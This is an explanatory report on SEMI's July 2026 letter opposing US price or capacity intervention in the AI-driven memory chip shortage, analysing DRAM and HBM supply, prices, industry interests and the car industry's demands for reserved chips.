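# SEMI's warning against US intervention in the memory chip market

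## Memory chips and the shortage of 2025 and 2026

On 1 July 2026 SEMI, a chip industry trade association, wrote to the US secretaries of state, the treasury, war and commerce about a worldwide shortage of memory chips. SEMI's *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026) warned them against "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions" and asked for tax, trade and permitting measures instead. Four weeks earlier, nine US trade associations whose members buy memory chips had asked the administration to address the shortage.

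### What the chips do

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds the data a computer is working on. It is fast, but it loses everything when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps data without power, so phones, memory cards and solid-state drives (SSDs) use it for long-term storage. A laptop has both, and shop listings call the DRAM "memory" and the NAND flash "storage".

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of thinned DRAM chips in a stack, with thousands of vertical connections running through it. Micron, the American memory maker, counts it among the harder memory products to manufacture. A stack holds up to a dozen DRAM chips and usually sits right next to the processor, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* (2026). One stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors, transfers 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes a second,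 according to Naji's *Total Recall*, a report for the investment bank William Blair. A module of DDR5, the standard memory of current PCs and servers, transfers only 50 to 100 gigabytes a second. An AI processor calculates so quickly that with slower memory it would spend much of its time waiting for data.

All other DRAM is called conventional DRAM. The term covers the DDR chips in PCs and ordinary servers, the low-power LPDDR chips in phones, and older types that makers of cars and network equipment still use.

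### From wafers to bits

A memory fab builds circuits layer by layer on blank wafers, then cuts each wafer into hundreds of chips. Because chips differ in capacity, the industry measures production in bits. Bit output is the number of wafers multiplied by the working chips per wafer and the bits per chip.

So a maker can produce more only by moving to a newer process that fits more bits on a wafer, making fewer faulty chips, or processing more wafers, which eventually requires building more cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where the machines stand. Micron said in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that it expected its newest process to supply most of its DRAM growth in 2026, and that cleanrooms were taking longer to build everywhere. It forecast that the industry would ship about 20 percent more DRAM bits in 2026 than in 2025. Demand has grown faster than that, and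 faster than the similar figure in SEMI's letter, 19 percent a year.

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's memory chips. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts their share of global supply at 95 percent. Recent sales figures are lower. For the third quarter of 2026, the research firm TrendForce gave Samsung 37.8 percent of world DRAM revenue, SK hynix 28.7 percent and Micron 20.6 percent, a total of 87 percent, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Most of the gap is the Chinese company CXMT, which had 9 percent in a rival count by Counterpoint Research, reported by the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026)). By Counterpoint's count, the three companies hold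 about 97 percent of the market outside CXMT, so 95 percent fairly describes what an American buyer faces.

Few new companies enter the memory market because it costs so much. A new memory fab costs $15 billion to $20 billion and usually takes several years to start up, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. Past slumps also drove several older rivals out of the market. Germany's Qimonda became insolvent in 2009, as did Japan's Elpida in 2012, which Micron then bought.

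### How AI demand reaches every other buyer

HBM needs far more wafer area than conventional DRAM for the same number of bits. Micron told investors in December 2025 that HBM's "trade ratio with DDR5" was three to one and rises with each generation of HBM. By June 2026 Micron put the ratio at "more than three times", according to a summary by S&P Global (2026).

Suppose a maker uses all 100 of its wafers for conventional DRAM. If the bits on one wafer count as one unit, its output is 100 units. The maker then moves 10 wafers to HBM.

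- The other 90 wafers still give 90 units of conventional DRAM, a loss of 10 percent.
- The 10 HBM wafers give 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3 units.
- Total output falls from 100 units to about 93.

AI customers gain 3.3 units and everybody else loses 10. At a ratio of four to one they would gain only 2.5.

Real makers also improve their processes while they do this, which reduces the effect on supply. If a better process puts 20 percent more bits on every wafer in the same year, the 90 conventional wafers give 108 units, so conventional supply grows by 8 percent instead of 20. If demand grows faster than supply, other buyers can run short even in a year when the factories make more conventional DRAM than ever.

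The makers had a good reason to shift to HBM. Naji says it sold for three to four times the price of ordinary DDR memory. If that is the price per bit, a wafer of HBM brought in at least as much revenue as a wafer of DDR, and up to a third more. Naji adds that HBM's margins were much better, even though it cost more to make and more of the chips were faulty.

AI also raises memory prices for everyone through a route separate from HBM, because data centers buy conventional DRAM in bulk for their ordinary servers. In May 2025, when Nvidia opened talks about its purchases for 2026, buyers still had the stronger bargaining position, and early HBM3E prices for 2026 were well below those of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*, which draws on TrendForce's research. In the third quarter, companies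 installed AI servers faster than expected. The big cloud companies began to stock up on DDR5, the shortage spread, and memory makers raised their prices.

This second route has since become very important. Counterpoint found that HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while revenue from DDR memory rose 500 percent, so HBM's share of the market shrank. Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves and rely heavily on ordinary server processors. Cloud AI systems used to have four graphics processors for every ordinary one, but the ratio is now two to one and heading toward one to one. Each ordinary processor in Nvidia's newest racks also comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly triple the previous amount. TrendForce likewise says contract prices rose that quarter mainly because North American cloud companies ordered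 extra server modules.

HBM does take wafers that could have made memory for phones, as the popular account has it, but that account leaves out a good deal. Carmakers are also bidding against Google and Amazon for much the same kind of chip. And HBM no longer clearly brings in more per wafer than other DRAM. TrendForce expects the next generation, HBM4, to sell for $3 to $5.50 a gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Counterpoint put the average across all DRAM at $1.90 already in the third quarter of 2026. If HBM4 takes three times as many wafers per gigabit, it would have to sell for $5.70 a gigabit to match that average in revenue per wafer, which is above the top of TrendForce's range.

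The share of the world's memory chips that goes to data centers is uncertain. The first CSIS piece cites projections of 50 to 70 percent of 2026 production, and the second gives a projection of roughly 70 percent. OpenAI reportedly signed agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40 percent of world output. That is a maximum, and it gives little indication of how much OpenAI has actually bought. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that memory would make up 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, and forecast 68 percent for 2027.

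### Prices: what buyers paid

Makers sell most memory at contract prices, which they negotiate with large customers for a month, a quarter or longer. Smaller lots trade daily at spot prices. Reports on the shortage often mix contract prices, spot prices and forecasts.

World DRAM revenue was $53.58 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). Three quarters later it was $192.6 billion, 3.6 times as much. Nearly all of the increase came from higher prices, since Counterpoint's figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* show revenue up 369 percent from the third quarter of 2025 and shipments up only about 4 percent.

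In November 2026, the latest month with figures, the contract price of standard PC DRAM rose for the eighth month in a row, to a record, but the rise slowed because PC sales were weak, according to the Korean business daily Edaily (Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026)). The price of NAND flash for memory cards and USB sticks fell for the first time in 23 months, after customers who could not get it, or would not pay for it, switched to other types. A day later Edaily, citing Japan's Nikkei, reported that DRAM had hit a record for the tenth month in a row, at more than double its price of late 2025, and that some Chinese companies were putting off purchases (Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026)).

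Spot prices have started to slip. On 27 November a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33, down 0.71 percent, according to 권 (2026) in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*. At that price, companies without a contract still pay about $3.77 a gigabit, roughly twice the third-quarter average for all DRAM.

### Prices: what forecasters expected

Most people quote TrendForce's forecasts, which lagged behind the market for months. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the expected increase in conventional DRAM prices for the fourth quarter of 2025 from 8–13 percent to 18–23 percent. SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) reported that the forecast had reached 45–50 percent four weeks later. TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) raised the forecast for the first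 quarter of 2026 from 55–60 percent to 90–95 percent, which would mean prices nearly doubling in three months.

The prices a maker receives can differ considerably from the forecasts. Micron's average DRAM price rose by about 17 percent in that same fourth quarter of 2025. This was the smallest rise of the three makers because Micron had settled its contracts earlier than its Korean rivals, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. The forecasts also cover only conventional DRAM, while Micron's average includes HBM.

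TrendForce expects conventional DRAM prices to rise another 10–15 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026, with the increases shrinking through 2027 to between zero and 5 percent a quarter in the second half. One reason is that long-term agreements now cap prices on nearly half of the volume customers buy. Another is that PC and phone makers are close to the most they can pay. The outlook for NAND is weaker. In October TrendForce expected NAND contract prices to rise 15–20 percent in the fourth quarter, but by late November it had cut that forecast to 8–13 percent and expected prices to fall in 2027.

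### What it has done to buyers

DRAM accounts for up to 30 percent of the input costs of a phone or laptop, according to CSIS, so device makers could not absorb the price increases for long. Apple raised the prices of several devices in June 2026. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, said that the company had tried to shield its customers but that "the situation has become unsustainable". Dell had started the year expecting to raise PC prices by 15 to 20 percent, and Lenovo announced higher laptop prices. Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms equipment maker, reported higher costs for its base stations. Carmakers have fewer options than most companies because testing and approving a new part takes them a long time, which makes it hard to change supplier.

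Low-priced devices are affected most. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, the minority on a congressional committee that deals with China, cite price rises of 15 to 25 percent on some consumer electronics and predict 22 percent fewer phones under $400 through 2027. Some of the increase doesn't appear in retail prices. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that PC brands have been fitting smaller SSDs in mainstream models, while phone makers have been drawing down their stocks of storage chips and buying just enough to stay on good terms with suppliers. The retailer Best Buy nevertheless reported that its customers were still buying laptops, at least for now.

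### Boom and bust

Memory makers have been through many price spikes, most of which ended badly for them. One company's standard DRAM chip does much the same job as another's, so they compete on price. Fabs take years to build, so supply cannot rise quickly when demand jumps. Prices soar, every maker orders new capacity, and it all arrives at about the same time, sometimes just as demand falls. By then the owners have already spent billions on the fabs, so they keep them running and sell the chips for whatever they can get.

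The last bust came in 2022 and 2023. People who had bought PCs and phones during the pandemic stopped buying, device makers worked through the chips they had in stock, prices collapsed, and all three memory makers lost money and cut production. CSIS puts world memory sales at $165 billion in 2024, up nearly 79 percent, which implies about $92 billion in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, the industry took in more than twice that 2023 total from DRAM alone. Good times can be years apart. Micron set a record for quarterly free cash flow in 2018 and did not beat it until late 2025.

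Some analysts think the boom-and-bust pattern has broken. *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, argues that memory "is no longer a cyclical commodity", because AI systems need more of it every quarter and have no off-season. IDC also thinks that the makers learned from earlier busts and are deliberately limiting bit output to let scarcity set the price. If so, the shortage is partly a choice, and a sensible one after the bust of 2023.

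The claim that the cycle is over looks weaker than it did in June. NAND prices have begun to turn, Chinese cloud companies have cut their SSD orders for 2027, and TrendForce expects the supply of NAND bits to grow by 25 to 30 percent that year. Past downturns began in the same way. DRAM has so far avoided this because North American buyers took up what the Chinese companies dropped. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), another CSIS analysis, lists future overcapacity among the risks of the present boom.

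### Who SEMI is

SEMI represents more than 3,000 companies across the chip manufacturing supply chain, including chipmakers, the firms that build their machines, and the suppliers of their chemicals, gases and other materials. It lobbies governments, publishes statistics on fab spending, runs the SEMICON trade shows and maintains technical standards that allow machines from different suppliers to work in the same fab.

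Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are members of SEMI, and they profit from high prices. Many other members sell to them and earn money when companies build or equip fabs. SEMI expects memory makers to spend $52 billion on equipment for their main fabs in 2026, up 29 percent. An equipment maker can be indifferent to the price of DRAM chips but still fear any policy that might make Micron reconsider its next factory. The companies that buy the chips have their own associations, nine of which signed the June request set out in NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026).

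## SEMI's case against steering prices or capacity

Joseph Stockunas, president of SEMI Americas, and Royal Kastens, SEMI's vice president of global public policy and advocacy, signed the letter of 1 July. SEMI (2025) had promoted Kastens, who works in Washington, to his post in December. The two officers wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The buyers' coalition had addressed its June letter, which NCTA published, only to Bessent and Lutnick.

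### The argument

SEMI's argument starts with demand. Stockunas and Kastens write that memory has always had cycles, but that AI data centers now put "unprecedented pressure" on supply. They expect memory makers' bit output to grow 19 percent a year and demand to grow faster. The shift of wafers to HBM will leave less memory for consumer devices. Carmakers, appliance makers and the defense industry are also short of DRAM. The surge in demand also strains the supply of chemicals, high-purity gases and other materials that fabs use.

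SEMI calls the memory shortage "demand-driven" in the subject line and opening paragraph. The term implies that companies building data centers caused the shortage. IDC attributes it partly to memory makers deliberately limiting bit output.

SEMI says the makers are already "maximally utilizing" their existing fabs and investing in new ones "as quickly as possible". The first claim does not refute IDC, because a company can run all its fabs at full capacity and still be slow to build new ones. For the second, SEMI cites figures on equipment spending.

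Memory makers are managing the shortage with long-term agreements and what SEMI calls "structural allocations to critical end sectors", which means setting chips aside for certain industries. SEMI does not name the industries or give the amounts. It says these arrangements make volumes easier to forecast and supply more predictable.

This admission is significant because it means SEMI's members are already deciding which customers get scarce chips. Many of the industry's long-term agreements also contain price ceilings. Makers accept these ceilings, which they negotiate with customers, presumably because they get something in return, such as a guaranteed order.

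SEMI concludes that the market is dealing with the problem through investment and long-term contracts. It says government can speed this up by making it easier to build, but should leave prices and output alone.

### What the figures measure

The spending figures come from a forecast that SEMI (2026) published two days before the letter. They cover equipment for fabs that use 300-millimeter wafers, the standard size for memory. SEMI expects memory makers to spend $52 billion in 2026, including $37 billion on DRAM and $14 billion on NAND flash, and $57 billion in 2027.

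The letter gives 19 percent as the yearly growth rate of both bit output and spending on memory equipment, apparently by coincidence. At that rate, the amount of memory produced doubles in four years, but SEMI gives no start or end date for the growth in output. The spending figure covers 2024 to 2029, and growth at that rate would multiply spending by about 2.4 over the period.

SiliconANGLE, The Next Web's *The chip industry has a warning for Trump* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix, Samsung, Micron among semiconductor industry group lobbying against government intervention* then changed the meaning of the first figure by reporting that memory *capacity* would grow by about 19 percent a year. Capacity normally means the number of wafers that fabs can process. SEMI's June forecast has that number rising only from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027, an increase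 of about 2 percent, or at most 5 percent allowing for rounding.

If bit output still grows by 19 percent, then, nearly all of the growth has to come from fitting more bits on each wafer:

- Bit output grows by a factor of 1.19.
- The number of wafers grows by a factor of 4.2 ÷ 4.1, or about 1.02.
- Bits per wafer must therefore grow by a factor of 1.19 ÷ 1.02, or about 1.16.

That is difficult while makers are also moving wafers to HBM, which yields fewer bits per wafer. SEMI acknowledges this in the forecast, describing growth in effective capacity as "moderated by technology migration and process complexity". Stockunas and Kastens cite the forecast in a footnote but leave out the wafer numbers and this caveat. A cabinet secretary who read only the letter could easily think the $52 billion is for new factories, when a good part of it pays for newer machines in existing ones.

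The figures are also worldwide, although the subject line refers to accelerating *domestic* production. Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026) summarizes a later SEMI forecast in which most of the investment goes to other countries. SEMI expects companies to start building 20 new 300mm fabs or production lines in 2026, for chips of all kinds, including three in the United States. It expects the Americas to account for $18.1 billion of the $149 billion that chipmakers will spend on 300mm equipment this year, or about 12 percent, and for about 18 percent of spending by 2029.

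SEMI was right that the makers were increasing their investment, and if anything it was too cautious. In the third quarter, SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) projected that spending on memory equipment would grow 32 percent in 2026 and 15 percent in 2027, up from 29 and 11 percent in the June forecast.

### Six recommendations

SEMI asks the administration to do the following:

1. Use trade agreements with allies and partner countries to increase the world's supply of memory, and to secure the critical minerals, chemicals and other materials that chipmaking needs.
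2. Ask the industry which regulations hold back memory capacity in the United States, and relax them.
3. Work with Congress to extend the 48D credit, the tax credit for chip factories, beyond 2026, at a rate that matches or beats what other leading economies offer.
4. Rewrite the rules for that credit so that it also covers chip design, suppliers of advanced materials and components, and packaging plants.
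5. Work with Congress on short-term tax relief for industries that the price increases have hit. This could include credits or deductions for consumers who buy certain electronics, and tax measures that stop the rising cost of equipment and materials from eating into companies' investment budgets.
6. Align federal and state rules and ease environmental permitting and other requirements that slow the building of fabs or the production of critical goods. As an example, SEMI suggests that the Food and Drug Administration speed up its approval of medical devices that use newer, easier-to-find types of memory.

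Most of the list concerns factories that do not exist yet. Only the fifth item and the medical example in the sixth could help anyone within months, and neither would increase the supply of chips. The consumer credit would have taxpayers cover part of the higher price. The FDA proposal would speed up approval for manufacturers that designed a medical device around an old memory type and may need new approval to sell a version with a current one. They could then stop competing for the old chips. This measure is small, and it is the only one in the letter aimed at a specific group of buyers who can't easily switch chips.

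SEMI had wanted the two changes to the 48D credit for some time. On 14 May SEMI (2026) and 23 member companies urged Congress to extend the credit, which pays back 35 percent of a qualifying investment, and to open it to makers of materials, chemicals and chip design software. They cited the growth of AI and the need for American competitiveness. Seven weeks later SEMI repeated the request in the letter, this time as a remedy for the memory shortage. The changes may well be a good remedy, but SEMI did not arrive at them by studying the shortage.

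SEMI kept lobbying after the letter, and later in July it took its members' tax executives to Capitol Hill (Jennifer Read, *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill*). In November it listed the extension among the main items for Congress to finish by the end of the year (박, 2026, *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*). By then, two senators, one from each party, had introduced a bill for a five-year extension.

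### "Prolonging the demand downturn"

Stockunas and Kastens give the warning in half a sentence. They write that targeted policies can help domestic supply, but that "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions risk prolonging the demand downturn".

This is an odd thing to write about a shortage. In July 2026, demand for memory was far above supply, as SEMI had explained on the previous page.

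The phrase "demand downturn" could be a slip. SEMI writes of a "demand-driven shortage" in the first paragraph, and somebody drafting or editing in a hurry could have garbled it. The sentence fits everything around it if it refers to a shortage instead.

It could also refer to the buyers of phones and computers. Their demand was falling because memory had made the devices expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that PC purchases fell by 7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and that experts expected a drop of 14 percent for the year. On this reading, SEMI fears that intervention would keep devices expensive and customers away for longer. The request for consumer tax credits fits this reading. But SEMI does not mention falling purchases anywhere else in the letter, and it would be strange to raise the point only in two unexplained words.

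A third possibility is that SEMI means the next bust. The industry calls the bad half of the memory cycle a "downturn", and SEMI (2026) used the word this way in an April forecast that AI demand would cushion downturns. A government that pushed makers into building too much could make the next one longer. But SEMI's wording doesn't fit this reading, because a downturn has to begin before anyone can prolong it. A warning about overbuilding would also undercut SEMI's own request for subsidies to build more.

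The slip is the most likely explanation. Journalists also read it that way, though most did not mention that they were interpreting. Bloomberg broke the story late on Thursday 2 July, according to SiliconANGLE. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, wrote that in SEMI's view steering prices or production would "deepen" the shortage. Tom's Hardware wrote that intervention "will worsen the shortage". Wang (2026), in *SEMI warns Trump admin against meddling in memory market*, more carefully wrote that it "could worsen" the shortage. A Times of India story, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *Chip sector group writes letter to treasury secretary Scott Bessent* (2026), describes political intervention as prolonging "economic pain".

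The Next Web and Tom's Hardware both quote the original sentence further down, but the difference in wording matters. SEMI wrote of a *risk*, which some of the reports presented as a certainty. And "prolonging" refers to how long the shortage lasts, while "deepen" and "worsen" suggest fewer chips or higher prices right away. A measure could do one without the other. If a government capped the price of DRAM for phones and a maker responded by canceling a fab due to open in 2029, phone makers would pay less in 2026, but the shortage would last longer. SEMI's sentence, with the slip corrected, describes that case quite well, while the headlines do not.

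Some outlets also got the senders wrong. TechNews reported in its headline, *記憶體荒延燒，SEMI 聯手美光、三星、SK 海力士警告美國政府* (2026), that SEMI had joined with Micron, Samsung and SK hynix to warn the US government, but none of the three companies signed.

### What SEMI does not name

SEMI never names an intervention it opposes. It does not mention price caps, export limits or government orders to reserve chips for particular industries. The Next Web added its own comparison when it wrote that SEMI prefers consumer tax breaks to "capping prices".

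The SEMI letter was probably responding to two earlier appeals, though Stockunas and Kastens mention neither. The buyers' coalition had asked for action four weeks before, and in April Senator Bernie Moreno's *Moreno Calls to Restrict Sale of Memory Chips Abroad* (2026) had urged Lutnick to make sure American carmakers got their chips first. Tom's Hardware, drawing on Bloomberg, presents the SEMI letter as coming after Moreno's.

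SEMI also does not mention Chinese memory chips, although Apple was then lobbying the same four secretaries for permission to buy them, according to The Next Web. Its first recommendation comes closest to the subject, proposing to increase world memory supply through agreements with "allies and partner nations". That presumably excludes China, but SEMI does not say that Chinese chips should be kept out.

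Leaving out names lets SEMI avoid a fight with a senator or with its members' customers, but it also makes the warning hard to apply. SEMI does not define "distort", and read literally the word covers a great deal. A tariff on imported chips changes their price. A tax credit worth 35 percent of a factory's cost changes decisions about capacity, as it is meant to. SEMI wants that credit extended, so it cannot oppose all government influence on capacity. It seems to be distinguishing measures that make a new fab more profitable from those that make it less profitable.

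That line would also explain a passage just before the recommendations, where SEMI warns that "constraints to critical inputs" for chipmaking machines can slow the expansion of fabs and tighten the supply of memory. It asks the administration to work out trade rules with the industry. Tariffs on parts and materials would be one such constraint, though SEMI does not use the word "tariff" here either.

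### The argument at its strongest

SEMI does not explain how intervention would cause the damage it warns about. The best explanation involves the boom-and-bust cycle and the cost of a fab.

In a hypothetical example, a memory maker is considering a new $20 billion fab. That price is at the upper end of the CSIS estimate, and the other figures are invented. The fab will run for ten years. In four of them, memory is scarce and the fab earns $8 billion a year after running costs. In the other six, memory is oversupplied and the fab only covers its running costs. Over its life it earns $32 billion, $12 billion more than it cost to build, so the maker builds it.

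Now suppose the government limits prices whenever they get painfully high, so that the fab earns only half as much in the good years, and nobody compensates the maker for the bad ones. The fab would bring in $16 billion, $4 billion less than it costs, so the maker doesn't build it. The maker needed the high profits of the boom years to cover the rest of the decade, though each year's cap may look reasonable to the officials who set it, since the maker still earns $4 billion that year.

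The possibility of price caps can discourage investment even if the government never imposes them. If the maker thinks there is a 50 percent chance of such caps, it will expect to get back $24 billion on average. A $4 billion gain is a poor return on a risky investment that ties up $20 billion for years. Promising that the cap is temporary may not help much. A fab that a company starts planning today will earn its money in the 2030s, and a company that has seen Washington cap prices in one shortage will wonder whether it will do so again in the next.

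Orders about capacity would have the same effect. A maker might build a fab because it expects to sell HBM to Nvidia on good terms. If the government can direct the fab's wafers to car chips whenever carmakers run short, the fab is worth less to the maker from the start.

The memory makers' losses in past busts give the argument some force. In its latest outlook, SEMI also expects equipment spending for 300mm fabs of all kinds to fall by 6 percent in 2030, about when fabs that companies are planning now would be reaching steady production.

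SEMI has also consistently stressed the importance of predictability. In May it warned Congress that the end of the 48D credit would create a "planning cliff". Kastens praised the administration's tax cuts for letting companies "commit the capital necessary for multi-year semiconductor manufacturing investments with confidence". Investors can lose confidence when a government might withdraw subsidies, as well as when it might impose controls. In their letter to the Commerce Department, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP quote an unnamed industry source on the Trump administration's approach to chip subsidies, who says that building memory fabs in the United States is "challenging" because "incentives are uncertain".

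### Who stands to gain

The three memory makers have the most obvious interest, since a price cap would directly reduce their profits. The consumer tax credit would also benefit them by helping people keep buying phones and laptops even when expensive memory raises the price.

SEMI represents more than the memory makers. Its international board has 18 members besides its chief executive, and none comes from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron. Fifteen represent suppliers of equipment, parts and materials, such as Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Entegris. Two run companies that package chips, and one chairs Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker that does not make memory.

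The memory makers are better represented on a second body, the Board of Industry Leaders, where SEMI lists one executive each from SK hynix and Samsung, alongside people from Applied Materials, ASML, KLA and Intel. Google, one of the largest customers for memory, also has a seat, held by the vice president who buys its custom chips. Micron has nobody on either board. Samsung and SK hynix were among the 23 companies that signed the May letter on the tax credit, but Micron was not.

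The suppliers are having a strong year. Lam's revenue in the quarter to 27 September was $8.2 billion, up 54 percent on a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Projects Wafer-Fabrication Equipment Spending Above $200 Billion in 2027* (2026). In July, SEMI (2026) expected yearly sales of wafer fab equipment to reach $200 billion in 2028. By October, Lam expected sales to pass that mark in 2027, and so did KLA, which makes inspection machines (Chen, *KLA*, 2026). Lam was worried about shortages of cleanrooms and some components. These shortages give the suppliers a direct reason to want faster permits and unobstructed trade in parts, two of SEMI's requests. Materials companies, which the 48D credit now excludes, would gain if it were widened.

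Memory makers and equipment makers do not want quite the same thing. If IDC is right, memory makers like some scarcity and would want to keep "capacity decisions" to themselves. Equipment makers would be happy to see all their customers build twice as many fabs. The letter suits both groups because it asks the government to pay for more capacity without requiring anyone to add it.

Differences among its members may also explain why SEMI is silent on Chinese chips. Any sale CXMT makes to an American company is one that Samsung, SK hynix or Micron might have made. But many of the equipment makers sell to Chinese fabs, and SEMI expects China to remain the largest market for chipmaking equipment through 2028. The chief executive of JCET, a Chinese packaging company, also sits on SEMI's international board.

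The suppliers' interest makes the warning a little more credible than if it had come from the memory makers alone. Lam and Tokyo Electron do not sell DRAM, so they would have little reason to oppose a price cap unless they thought it would reduce their orders. The memory makers would oppose a cap whether or not it delayed any fabs, so their opposition does not help show whether it would. SEMI has access to both groups and tracks more than 400 fabs and production lines individually, yet it gives the four secretaries no estimate of how much any form of intervention would reduce investment.

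## The case for reserving memory for carmakers, device makers and households

Buyers of memory and their allies had been asking Washington to intervene since the spring. In a March article for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, *Financial Markets Are Sounding the Alarm on Memory Chips*, Tews (2026) proposed a formal inquiry into how the shortage was affecting American manufacturers, and two weeks later a senator asked for much more than an inquiry.

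### Moreno's letter

On 14 April Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, wrote to Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that carmakers in his state were warning of plants going "line down", meaning assembly would stop, as early as May. He did not name the companies or the plants. The car industry supports about 329,400 jobs in Ohio, nearly one in ten. Moreno recalled the chip shortage that began in 2020, when carmakers halted their lines and furloughed workers.

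Only one of the three memory makers, Micron, produces memory in the United States. Moreno therefore asked the Commerce Department to work with all three companies to ensure that the US auto industry is "fully supplied", and to put domestic demand first. He did not say how to do this or which customers should get less.

Moreno's office published the letter under a headline saying he called to "Restrict Sale of Memory Chips Abroad" until American carmakers have what they need, but the letter does not ask for that. It asks three companies to look after carmakers, which relies on persuasion, at least at first. Restricting exports would require an order, and that order would miss most of the supply because it could cover only chips made in the United States. In April, those came mainly from Micron's plant in Manassas, Virginia, because the company's new fabs in Idaho and New York were not yet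 producing. The Manassas plant does make the older types of memory that cars use most.

Moreno also cited an S&P Global forecast that memory prices could rise 70 to 100 percent in 2026. That range appears in an analysis by Bouchaud and S (2025) for the company's car research division, where it applies to new contracts for car DRAM. Moreno left out their view of car production, which was much less worried than Moreno's. They expected carmakers to get the volume they needed if they paid as much per wafer of chips as other industries did. They did not expect higher prices to reduce car production, though they allowed for a few stoppages, mostly from panic buying.

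### Did any plant stop?

There is no sign that an Ohio plant stopped in May for lack of memory. That month S&P Global (2026) wrote that chips were still available to buyers who would pay more, and that the shortage was "not a volume crisis yet". In mid-July the head of electronics purchasing at Stellantis, which builds Jeeps in Toledo, Ohio, said the company had not had to adjust production, according to Carscoops' *AI Is Eating All The Chips Your Next Car Needs* (2026). BMW had left its output unchanged, and Volkswagen said its memory supply was intact. Companies tend to play down supply problems, but they would find it hard to hide a stopped assembly line.

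Two later stoppages could easily be mistaken for effects of a memory shortage. Ford canceled all shifts at its F-150 pickup plant in Dearborn, Michigan, from 24 to 29 September because of a supply problem. Reuters could not identify the problem, according to Claims Journal's *Ford F-150 Truck Production Down Nearly A Week at Michigan Plant* (2026). Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, soon said the company had resolved it, as KSL's *Ford F-150 supplier disruption to impact third-quarter sales, CEO says* reported.

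In November Stellantis said that a shortage of electronic components for engine control units had seriously disrupted production of several Fiat models in Italy, and that the disruption could last into December. *Stellantis warns chip shortages could disrupt Fiat production in Italy* (Yang, 2026) does not identify the components as memory, and they may well be something else, because cars use DRAM mainly in their screens and driver-assistance computers.

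The shortage has cost carmakers and their suppliers money. A Bosch executive said in November that higher DRAM prices had added about €2 billion to the group's costs worldwide, according to *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits* (Yicai Global, 2026). *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars* (Morales, 2026) reports that General Motors warned in July of large cost increases and that the Chinese carmaker BYD raised the price of its driver-assistance package by 20 percent.

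The amounts per car are modest, though. Bouchaud and S put the DRAM in a very small car at about $24 in 2025, and in a premium car with advanced screens and driver assistance at more than $150. If the price of DRAM quadruples, the small car costs $72 more to build and the premium car about $450 more. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Crisis in the Automotive Industry* (2026) calls the effect of a rise of that size on the cost of a car unwelcome but "not huge".

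### Why carmakers and device makers cannot switch quickly

A carmaker that runs out of one kind of memory usually can't substitute another. The main processors in the computers that run the dashboard screen and the driver-assistance system work only with certain generations of memory. Many cars use DDR4 or its low-power version, LPDDR4, which are a generation behind the memory in current PCs. To move such a system to LPDDR5, engineers may have to choose a new processor, redesign the circuit board, adapt the software and retest everything. Bouchaud and S gave the industry about two years to do this.

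Even a familiar type of chip needs testing when it comes off a new production line. Micron began making DDR4 on a newer process at Manassas in May 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, but expected the chips to pass qualification, the testing that customers require, only by the end of the year.

Carmakers also can't easily leave out the features that use the memory. Regulators, especially in Europe, require many driver-assistance functions. Others improve a car's safety rating, and large screens help sell cars. S&P Global expects carmakers that run short to save their chips for expensive cars instead and build fewer cheap ones, which earn little profit. Buyers of the cheapest cars would then lose out, although those cars need the fewest chips.

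The older memory is also disappearing. Bouchaud and S warned in December 2025 that supplies for cars would dry up quickly from 2028 "no matter how much automakers are willing to pay". They forecast that all ten of the leading dashboard designs and eight of the ten leading driver-assistance designs that year would still use DDR4 or LPDDR4. This danger is more serious than the one Moreno described, because carmakers could not solve it by paying more.

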